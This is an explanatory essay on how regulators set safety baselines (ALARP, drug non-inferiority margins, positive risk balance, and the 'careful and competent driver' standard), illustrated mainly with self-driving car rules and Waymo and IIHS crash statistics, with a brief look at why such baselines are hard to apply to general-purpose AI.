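# Human-performance and standard-of-care baselines in safety regulation, and their use for general-purpose AI

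## What is a safety baseline, and what must it specify?

A safety baseline is what a regulator compares a risk with to judge whether it is acceptable. Almost everything useful carries some risk, so regulators usually make a comparison. For example, they ask whether a product hurts fewer people than what it replaces, or whether its maker took the precautions usual in its industry. Such comparisons are routine for medicines and workplaces, and regulators are now working them out for self-driving cars. They are much less settled for AI systems that perform many kinds of task, where it is often unclear what to compare the system with.

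Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, counts 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles in its own data, over 271.3 million miles to June 2026. It puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77. The argument for its cars is that they have fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers do, even though people still get hurt.

A new drug need not do better than the old one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes trials meant to show that a treatment is "not worse by more than a clinically acceptable amount". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects employers to adopt a precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, employers may therefore have to take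 a precaution even when its costs exceed its benefits. For example, a factory owner may have to pay for a machine guard that costs more than the injuries it would prevent.

These verdicts look inconsistent because each regulator makes a different comparison. The car is compared with human drivers and passes because it beats them. The drug is compared with an existing drug minus an allowance, so it can pass without beating that drug. For the guard, the comparison is with the price of the guard itself, and the regulator requires it even though it loses money.

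### Six things to fix

"Safer than a human" is not yet a baseline that anyone can apply. Someone has to settle six things first.

- The comparator is the person, product or practice that supplies the baseline. "Human drivers" leaves this open, since the average driver includes the drunk and the sleepy and a careful driver does not.
- The outcome is the harm that gets counted. Waymo points out that operators of automated cars must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, while most records of human crashes start with damage serious enough for a police report. Comparing the two raw counts would be meaningless.
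- Exposure is the amount of activity over which harm is counted, such as miles driven or patients treated.
- The margin is how much worse than the comparator the new system may be, or how much better it must be.
- Confidence is how sure the regulator must be that the result is not luck. EMA asks for the whole 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that the data leave plausible) to lie on the right side of the margin. This holds the chance of wrongly passing a drug to 2.5%.
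- The domain is the set of conditions in which the comparison holds. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with a rate of 3 would be clearly worse than the humans in Phoenix and more than twice as good as those in San Francisco.

An invented case shows how much hangs on each choice. A warehouse company tries out driverless forklifts for 200,000 hours, and they injure eight people, or 4 per 100,000 hours. Its human drivers injure 5 per 100,000 hours. On the plainest reading the machines are safer and should pass. Now change one element at a time and leave the others alone:

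| Element changed | New choice | Machines against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Only drivers with five years' experience, who injure 3 per 100,000 hours | 4 against 3: fail |
| Outcome | Only injuries that need hospital treatment (two of the machines' eight) | 1 against 0.6: fail |
| Exposure | Pallets moved, at 12 an hour for machines and 20 for people | 3.3 against 2.5 per million pallets: fail |
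| Margin | Machines must injure at least 30% fewer people | 4 against a ceiling of 3.5: fail |
| Confidence | The 95% interval must lie wholly below the human rate | 1.7 to 7.9 against 5: fail |
| Domain | Flat indoor halls, the only place the machines ran, where people injure 3.5 per 100,000 hours | 4 against 3.5: fail |

Nobody in this example cheated or miscounted. Exposure is perhaps the easiest element to overlook. A slow machine spends more hours on each pallet, so counting injuries by the hour makes it look safer than it is. Unlike the other failures, the failure on confidence could be fixed with more data. If the machines ran for two million hours and injured eighty people, their rate would still be 4, but the interval would shrink to between 3.2 and just under 5. They would then barely pass, if we treat the human rate as known exactly.

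The choices have to be made before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the company in the example would measure exposure in hours because that favors the machines, and a union opposed to them would measure it in pallets.

### Four kinds of baseline

Regulators specify these elements in different ways, and some omit a few of them. An absolute limit, for instance, has no comparator. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* suggests that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 is about the most that any substantial group of workers should bear for a large part of their working lives. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Risks above these limits are normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE acknowledges that the limits rarely constrain activities in practice. The actual rate in British construction, for example, was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000.

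The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff wrote in *Acceptable Risk* (1994) that a fixed level of acceptable risk is attractive because it settles arguments about values when an agency sets the standard, after which technical staff can check compliance "mechanically". But he thought a single level for all technologies was indefensible, because people accept a risk together with whatever comes with it. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the standards in use and found no level that was acceptable in all cases.

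Waymo's figures are based on comparison with existing performance. One version of this approach, called positive risk balance in European discussions of automated driving, requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) discuss it alongside an older French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". Another such comparison is non-inferiority, the finding that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

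A fleet could be safer overall, halving the total number of injuries, and still injure more cyclists than before. Fischhoff objected to totals for this reason and proposed that a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society. That rule is very demanding, and he expected to need compromises to make it workable. A less demanding approach is to count the outcome separately for each group that might be worse off.

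A standard of conduct is mainly about what someone did, not how much harm resulted. In most cases, HSE inspectors compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. HSE says an employer who wants to do something else must show that it works at least as well. European rules for approving automated cars likewise refer to a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle". Such a standard has an advantage where accidents are rare, because an inspector can apply it to a single machine or decision without waiting for statistics. But it becomes outdated as good practice falls behind what engineers know. Replacing it with a rule to always use the best technology available would lead to absurd results, though. HSE notes that furniture makers would then have to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

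The last kind of baseline weighs cost against risk. British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Used alone, this kind of baseline sets no upper limit on risk, because a very dangerous activity would pass if making it safer cost enough.

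The wording of a rule can decide whether cost is weighed against risk. *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* require fixed guards around dangerous moving parts wherever "practicable", so cost may not be weighed against risk for the guard on a factory machine. For other hazards, such as objects that a machine throws out, the regulations require prevention where "reasonably practicable", as HSE's *Safe use of work equipment* sets out. The word "reasonably" brings in the comparison of cost with risk.

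### How safe is safe enough?

The American engineer Chauncey Starr gave the general question behind safety baselines its modern form in a 1969 paper. He assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so that accident records would reveal which risks people accept. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he found that the public will accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, and that the acceptable risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit. These numbers did not hold up when Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). They got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones, the latter from just three data points. They concluded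 that the results depended far too much on assumptions and the handling of the data, but noted that Starr had attached proper caveats, which people who cited him tended to drop.

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues directly asked seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and Slovic and colleagues report the same pattern from later surveys. As Starr had claimed, people tolerated more risk from activities they saw as highly beneficial, but their tolerance also depended on familiarity, control and the potential for catastrophe, as well as voluntariness.

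Surveys have their own weakness, since respondents can say that a risk should be lower without giving anything up to reduce it. Still, the finding raises a difficulty for any baseline built on existing performance. A driverless car that matches the present crash rate is no worse than what people live with, but they may not find that level of risk acceptable. Starr's method assumed that they do.

### What a proof needs

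Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property. An engineer writes a model of the system and its surroundings, then states the property in a precise language. The proof, which a computer usually checks, establishes that no behaviour possible in the model breaks the property. For a lift, the property might be that the car is standing still at a floor whenever the doors are open. Tests sample only some of the lift's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every behaviour in the model, including sequences of button presses that nobody thought to try. If the model leaves out a way that a sensor can fail, the real lift may still open its doors onto an empty shaft.

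The condition on the doors is an example of a harm property: a precise condition on a system's behaviour or effects that is meant to exclude harm and that someone can check. It is easy to write because the dangerous situation is a simple state of the machine. "This car is never involved in a crash that injures someone" is about as short, but it is false of any car that shares the road with others, because another driver can always run into it. No amount of mathematics will prove a false statement. The engineer needs a weaker claim than "never", and the word "safe" gives no hint of how much weaker. Either a limit or a comparator has to fill the gap:

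```
Limit:        P(H | S, D) ≤ p
Comparison:   P(H | S, D) ≤ P(H | C, D) + m
```

Here P(H | S, D) is the probability of the harm H, per unit of exposure, when the system S operates in the domain D. The limit is p, the comparator is C, and the margin is m. The margin is positive if the system may be somewhat worse than the comparator and negative if it must be better. Every symbol must be defined before there is a definite claim to prove.

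Five of the six elements appear directly in the comparison. The sixth, confidence, still matters because of C, even though a proof either works or doesn't. The crash rate of human drivers comes from counting crashes, so the right-hand side is an estimate with its own confidence interval. The model of the domain also depends on data.

Standards of conduct must be translated into measurable criteria before they can be used in a proof. Op den Camp and de Gelder illustrate this with a United Nations regulation for automated driving. Its rule on following distance specifies a measure and a threshold, so every test ends in a pass or a fail. Another rule forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To apply it, one must first work out which collisions a competent human could have prevented, which Op den Camp and de Gelder describe as a research topic in its own right. Balancing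 cost against risk is even harder to reduce to a formula, and HSE says that no simple one exists for ALARP.

A proof is an extreme case of the mechanical checking that Fischhoff described, because all the value judgements are made in writing the property and none in checking it. This works for a lift but much less well for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that perform many kinds of task in settings nobody fixes in advance, such as chatbots that draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. When a user asks a chatbot about a drug dose, the comparator might be a pharmacist, a web search or the leaflet in the box. The next user may want help with a tax return, which requires a different comparator and definition of harm. There is also no obvious unit of exposure equivalent to the mile. Harm per conversation means little because one conversation may be a question about spelling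 and another a week of unsupervised programming.

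## Which human driver must a self-driving car match, and by how much?

A human baseline is much easier to set for driving than for a chatbot, because driving is a single task, millions of people already do it, and the mile is a natural unit of exposure. Regulators still have to choose which human drivers to compare the machine with, and that choice could change the acceptable crash rate by a factor of two or three.

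### How far apart are average and careful drivers?

American statistics give a rough idea of how much drunk, speeding and distracted drivers worsen the average. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 40,901 people died on US roads in 2023. About 30% of them died in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, 29% in crashes involving speeding, and 8% in crashes involving distraction, which police often cannot detect. These shares overlap because drunk drivers often speed, so at least one of the three factors played a part in between 30% and 67% of deaths.

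Suppose that none of these people would have died if everyone had driven carefully. Deaths would then fall to between 33% and 70% of their present level, so careful driving would be about 1.4 to 3 times as safe as average driving. This estimate is crude. It overstates the gap because some of the drunk drivers would have crashed sober, but it also understates it because the three shares leave out tiredness and running red lights.

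If careful drivers crash half as often as average drivers, a self-driving car that crashes 10% less often than average drivers still crashes 1.8 times as often as careful ones. A sober, attentive person who switches to that car increases their risk of a crash, even though total harm falls if the people who switch are typical drivers.

### From a positive balance to a careful driver

Positive risk balance owes much of its influence to an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry. The commission's 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, held that the state should license automated systems only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Under this rule, risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep the technology off the road if the balance is positive. The rule does not specify how much safer the systems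 must be, so in principle any improvement would be enough. It also does not specify which human drivers to compare them with, and people usually take it to mean human driving as it is, including drunk driving.

British lawyers looked for something more specific. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reported on automated vehicles in 2022. As the Department for Transport explains in *Automated vehicles* (2026), they had consulted on three possible standards:

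- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. A car's compliance with the fault standard might be easier to prove, because it does not depend on other people driving well. But the standard would let a car hit a pedestrian who stepped out illegally, even if an alert human could have stopped in time. The commissions did not choose a standard and instead recommended that the law require a minister to publish one. The government of the day then proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its own consultation supported and 39% opposed.

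The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains two of these ideas. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads will be safer with these vehicles than without them.

A fleet can meet one of these aims and miss the other. Suppose average drivers injure 10 people per 100 million miles and careful drivers injure 5 (the figures are invented). A fleet that injures 8 over the same distance misses the first aim, but it makes the roads safer wherever it replaces average drivers. A fleet that injures 5 meets the first aim, but if it is so cheap and convenient that 100 million miles of human driving become 250 million miles of automated driving, injuries rise from 10 to 12.5. Testing a single vehicle can't show whether the second aim is met, because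 that depends on total injuries across the country.

Parliament left the phrase "careful and competent" undefined. The minister Anthony Browne told MPs that its meaning would emerge from a detailed consultation (Hansard, *Automated Vehicles Bill (First sitting)*, 2024).

### Why Britain chose behaviours over a number

That consultation opened on 17 June 2026 with a draft of ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should, for example, follow traffic law, keep control, predict hazards, adapt to the weather and behave in ways other road users can understand. The Department for Transport proposed the lowest safety standard the Act permits, a level equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers.

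Respondents to an earlier call for evidence had suggested a numerical target. Vehicles might need to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest few percent of them. The department rejected the idea for several reasons:

- Proving that a vehicle meets such a target takes a great deal of driving, and British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
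- Crash rates vary between types of road, and there is often too little local data to set a benchmark.
- Official statistics miss some collisions, and problems with data collection in some police forces make local comparisons unreliable.
- Crashes are a lagging measure. The minister has to decide before the vehicle goes on sale or into service, when most of its crashes have yet to happen.

A standard based on observable behaviour avoids these problems, because an examiner can watch a vehicle on a test track or in a simulation before anyone rides in it. It also fits how people think about good driving. At six workshops held by the department, participants talked about anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and hardly ever about casualty rates. Britain's driving test agency has already adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority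 is considering a similar approach, which would compare the vehicle with a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.

The weak point in the department's argument is that careful and competent behaviour may not guarantee a low crash rate. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer. But its summary of the call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), mentions research which found that new drivers become significantly safer in the months after they pass their test, even though they had already shown an examiner the right behaviours. One respondent also pointed out that automated vehicles vary less than people do, so they could make the same mistake every time a particular situation comes up.

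The draft also relies partly on numbers. Its tenth principle requires manufacturers that compare their vehicle with human drivers to use data representing British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so outperforming the average driver would not be enough. The transport secretary must also report every year on the national fleet's performance and whether it meets both aims of the Act. This will require an estimate of how often careful and competent drivers crash. The draft gives no figure, and police records do not separate miles driven carefully from miles driven carelessly.

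The consultation on the draft statement of safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The statement was still a draft on 27 November, when Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reported a complaint from the Institute of the Motor Industry that the draft omits competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate automated vehicles. The industry association ITS UK supports the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics. The responsible minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that he expected to lay the final statement before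 it in 2027.

### The new United Nations rules

Britain's choice also keeps it in line with new international rules. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted two texts on automated driving, each under a different treaty. One, a draft of UN Regulation 185, would become part of the system set up by a 1958 agreement, under which countries including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China, and countries have to bring it into their own law.

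Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. If more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day, and until then it remains a draft. A country that objects in time will not have to apply it, even if the others go ahead. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly a month after the vote, which was far too early for Regulation 185.

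Regulation 185 requires, as a general concept, that an automated system be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver", but it does not list tests that would establish this. In minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

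In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance on how a manufacturer could argue that its car drives as well as a careful human. The proposal was for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) of UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, and the document will accompany the regulation. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they have interpreted "careful driver", taking national differences into account. They may compare the system with a reference driver or show that it behaves as a careful driver would. A fuller version of the guidance on the UNECE server allows manufacturers to combine the two approaches, with no presumption that either is better.

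On a street lined with parked cars, a child might run out from between two of them. With a reference driver, the manufacturer estimates, often with a computer model, how quickly an attentive human would have braked, and checks whether its car does at least as well. With the behavioural approach, it checks whether the car had slowed down and moved away from the parked cars before the child appeared. A car that brakes very quickly but doesn't anticipate hazards could pass the first check and fail the second, while a cautious car that reacts slowly might do the reverse.

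A manufacturer that is free to choose its approach can therefore pick the one that makes its product look best. The requirement to explain the choice offers some protection, provided the approval authority is willing to reject a poor explanation. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, defends the flexible approach because it thinks no single metric will work for every vehicle in every domain. It also thinks that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be "largely ineffective" until automated vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones. That seems too strong, since Waymo already compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, although such comparisons provide little evidence about very different vehicles and places.

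### A number in European law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. A footnote suggests that manufacturers could aim for at most 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The number is "indicative", and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 and left the footnote unchanged.

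Counting deaths by the hour favours slow vehicles, as in the earlier forklift example. In ten million hours, a car averaging 50 km/h covers 500 million kilometres, while a shuttle averaging 20 km/h covers 200 million. The shuttle could therefore kill two and a half times as many people per kilometre as the car and still meet the same hourly target.

A regulator could not check the figure before approval either. The target allows one death in ten million hours of operation. EU rules have limited most types of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and a fleet of that size, with each vehicle running twelve hours a day, would need about a year and a half to complete those hours. The figure is useful mainly in design, where engineers can use it to work out how often a sensor or a braking decision can be allowed to fail.

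The EU regulation does not settle which human driver is the baseline. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, which seems to mean the average driver. But it also directs manufacturers to set their targets in light of accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology, where these are available. These three imply different levels of safety, and the regulation does not rank them.

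In easier settings, the EU sets a standard without comparing the car to a human driver. The 2026 amendment removes the limit on the number of cars that can park themselves at up to 30 km/h, and requires these cars to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. This is feasible because a slow car in a car park can nearly always stop. A regulator could not require the same on a motorway, where a car may be unable to avoid a collision caused by someone else's mistake.

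### The case for a low bar

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the best-known argument for early deployment. Kalra and Groves modelled future US road deaths under a policy that allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and under policies that waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they tried, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Slightly safer cars begin preventing deaths as soon as they are on the road. In the model, cars also improve as they gain experience, so delaying deployment may also delay the arrival of nearly perfect cars.

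The argument for deploying self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than the average human driver is strong if the only goal is to minimise total deaths and the public stays calm. It is doubtful that the public will stay calm. A large fleet that is 10% safer than average will still kill many people, some through mistakes that no sober human would make. If the public reacts by demanding a ban, the much safer cars that would have followed will also be delayed.

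The choice has also changed since 2017. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is now less than a fifth of its human benchmark, so a rule requiring cars to be three times as safe as the average driver would probably not hold Waymo back, at least in the cities where it operates, but it would hold back weaker competitors. Whether this leads to more deaths depends on how quickly the better companies could expand in their place, which the original comparison of policies leaves out.

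### What does the public want?

Surveys tend to find that people want much more than a small improvement. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for respondents to tolerate them. That is more than the 1.4 to 3 times estimated above for careful drivers. Part of the reason may be that a passenger cannot brake, since earlier research on risk had already found that control matters.

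Exact multiples are hard to interpret because people who ask for self-driving cars to be five times safer than today's cars may not know how safe today's cars are. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, a British survey by DG Cities, found that 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the country's roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. DG Cities also found that setting the standard above a careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support, so people do seem to want more safety, even if the multiple they give is unreliable.

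Participants in the British workshops may well have approved of a more demanding standard than the one the government is proposing, so the workshops are weaker evidence than they seem that people will settle for less. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants broadly accepted the careful and competent driver once they understood that this meant better than average. It describes the standard as that of "the very best drivers". But the department's consultation contrasts careful drivers with people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated, and an ordinary driver can be sober, attentive and unimpaired. Participants also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incidents described to them.

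### Is a higher standard too vague?

Many respondents to the call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard. Some saw it as accepting the present number of deaths, and others considered it unambitious for machines that never get tired and can see in several directions at once. Industry replied that nobody has defined a higher standard or explained how to measure it. It added that a higher standard would impose British requirements on top of the UN rules and delay the benefits of self-driving cars. The Department for Transport largely agreed with industry. It noted that when people described better-than-careful driving, they mostly listed the same behaviours as for careful driving.

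If vagueness rules out a higher standard, it ought to rule out the "careful and competent" standard too, because the department admits that the call for evidence produced no clear definition of that either. A higher standard can also be precise. "A third as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers in the same area" is easier to measure than anything about careful drivers, because average drivers are the only ones for whom both crashes and miles are on record.

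A regulator cannot use such a standard to decide whether a new vehicle may start driving, because the data come only after deployment. This suggests using both kinds of test at different times, and some respondents proposed something similar, according to the Department for Transport's summary. Before deployment, the regulator would check whether the manufacturer had followed good design, testing and engineering practice. It would then compare the vehicles with human drivers as data came in, and could restrict a fleet that behaved well in tests but crashed too often. The argument about delay would be much weaker, because the demanding numerical standard would apply only to vehicles already on the road.

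Alignment with UN rules is a better argument for the government's choice. A manufacturer that needs separate evidence for a fairly small market may launch elsewhere first. This is a reason to keep Britain's entry test the same as other countries', but it has less bearing on how strictly Britain should judge a fleet's record afterwards.

### Who bears the risk?

Fischhoff's objection to totals also applies to self-driving cars. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, by the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, argues that a net reduction in harm is not enough to make a vehicle acceptable, partly because a fleet could save lives overall while putting more pedestrians at risk.

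In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year. Automated cars replace them and kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians a year. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, so the risk balance is clearly positive. But ten more pedestrians die each year, while the people who chose to ride in the cars get all the safety gains, comfort and convenience.

The German commission saw this problem, and its rules forbid those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. The European Commission's regulation similarly forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside it in an emergency. Both rules seem to be written for cases where a car chooses between possible victims. But the extra deaths in the imaginary city could happen without any such choice, for example if the cars are worse at detecting people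 in dark clothing.

Britain's draft comes closer to dealing with this. The Department for Transport believes that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group of road users. But the draft's sixth principle is weaker, since it rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. A fleet that caused ten more pedestrian deaths but forty fewer occupant deaths should fail by the department's stated belief, but its manufacturer could argue that it meets the principle because the added risk to pedestrians is not disproportionate.

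The main available record shows little sign of such a transfer so far. The department cites Waymo's figures of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. But a problem could affect a much smaller group than these broad categories. In the 2024 Hansard debate, an MP pointed out that blind people are trained to keep to kerbs and corners, and that a driver who noticed them would allow for this. Browne accepted that automated vehicles probably could not yet tell blind pedestrians from others.

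Crash statistics would take a very long time to reveal a higher risk to pedestrians who use white canes, because there are so few of them. A behavioural test can reveal it before the car is on the road, by putting such a pedestrian at the kerb and watching what the car does.

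## How do we know whether a self-driving fleet beats human drivers?

Crash statistics are much more useful for measuring injuries in general than injuries to small groups such as blind pedestrians. Waymo publishes the most complete set. The comparison needs four numbers: the fleet's crashes and miles, and human drivers' crashes and miles. Waymo records its own miles and must report its crashes to the federal government. Most of the difficulty comes from the human numbers, which are estimates.

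### From two rates to 82%

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles and the two injury rates given earlier are enough to work out the reduction:

```
Expected at the human rate:   3.77 × 271.3  ≈ 1,023 crashes
Observed:                     0.67 × 271.3  ≈   182 crashes
Difference:                   1,023 − 182   =   841 crashes
Reduction:                    1 − 0.67/3.77 ≈    82%
```

Waymo includes crashes that other drivers caused, and injuries to people outside its cars.

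Chance explains very little of this reduction. With 182 crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 156 to 210, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85% if the benchmark were exactly right. Crashes with a serious injury or death are much rarer, so the estimate for them is less certain. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, with an interval from 85% to 99%. The count of 3 could also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and some reports arrive late. A fourth crash would lower the reduction to 93%.

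More driving narrows these intervals but does nothing to correct a wrong benchmark.

### Building the human benchmark

Police records are the main source of data on human crashes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the recorded human injury rate by almost half. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, so if people in Waymo's cities report a larger share of their crashes, the correction is too large and overstates Waymo's advantage. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any unreported human crashes in those categories make its cars look worse than they are.

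The benchmark should also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has matched them, yet it looks twice as bad next to a rate of one crash per 200 miles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so confusing the two seriously understates a fleet's advantage. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, list six earlier sets of benchmarks that do not count crashed vehicles.

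Waymo also matches the benchmark to the places where its cars drive. Suppose people in a city crash 6 times per million miles in the centre and 2 times in the suburbs. If a quarter of human driving takes place in the centre, the rate for the whole city is 3. A robotaxi service with three-quarters of its miles in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5, the rate at which people would crash if they drove the same mix. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) describes Waymo's method, which weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles Waymo drives there. The benchmark could still be too high if the cars avoid the worst junctions within an area, since they would get credit for driving well when they had only chosen an easier route. It could be too low if they spend more time than other cars at busy kerbs.

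The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and leaves out freeways, where crashes are less frequent. Including freeways would lower the human crash rate and make Waymo's cars look worse on the streets where they mostly drive. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues prepared separate benchmarks for when robotaxis drive on freeways in large numbers. These benchmarks range from 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta.

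Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human mileage data are annual averages, which do not show how much people drive at each hour. There is some evidence that this makes Waymo look worse than it should. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the human benchmark crash rate is too low. But the same pattern would appear if robotaxis drove worse at night. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, use a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks that adjust for the time of day.

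### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. They accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi total instead of adding estimated crashes to the human one. They read companies' descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the incidents.

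Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% below the human rate of 1.49.

This is very close to Waymo's 82%, but the rates behind the two figures are very different. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported injuries, without which its figure would be about 4.6. Most of the rest is presumably due to geography, though it is a large difference for geography to explain. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most.

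The comparison least favourable to Waymo uses its own injury count, which includes minor and merely alleged injuries, and the IIHS rates for humans, which include only injuries that police recorded. Even on this unfair comparison, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 55% below the human rate overall and 47% below it in San Francisco. We can therefore be much more confident that Waymo's cars beat average drivers on injury crashes than that the reduction is 82%.

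The IIHS method has its own weakness, because it may miss some reportable crashes. Company reports mention police involvement in 68% of the incidents that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they judged too minor. Teoh and colleagues conclude that their count is conservative, since police apparently weren't involved in many of the crashes they included. But the group judged too minor is far larger, and together the percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Perhaps police get involved in minor robotaxi crashes that they would ignore if the car were anyone else's. If not, and if Waymo's driverless crashes were undercounted to the same extent, the reduction would be about 64% instead of 68%.

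The results also vary by city. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two such crashes.

### Which crashes disappear?

The reduction in injury crashes is far from even. These are some of the types in Waymo's data:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rate | Observed | Change |
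|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
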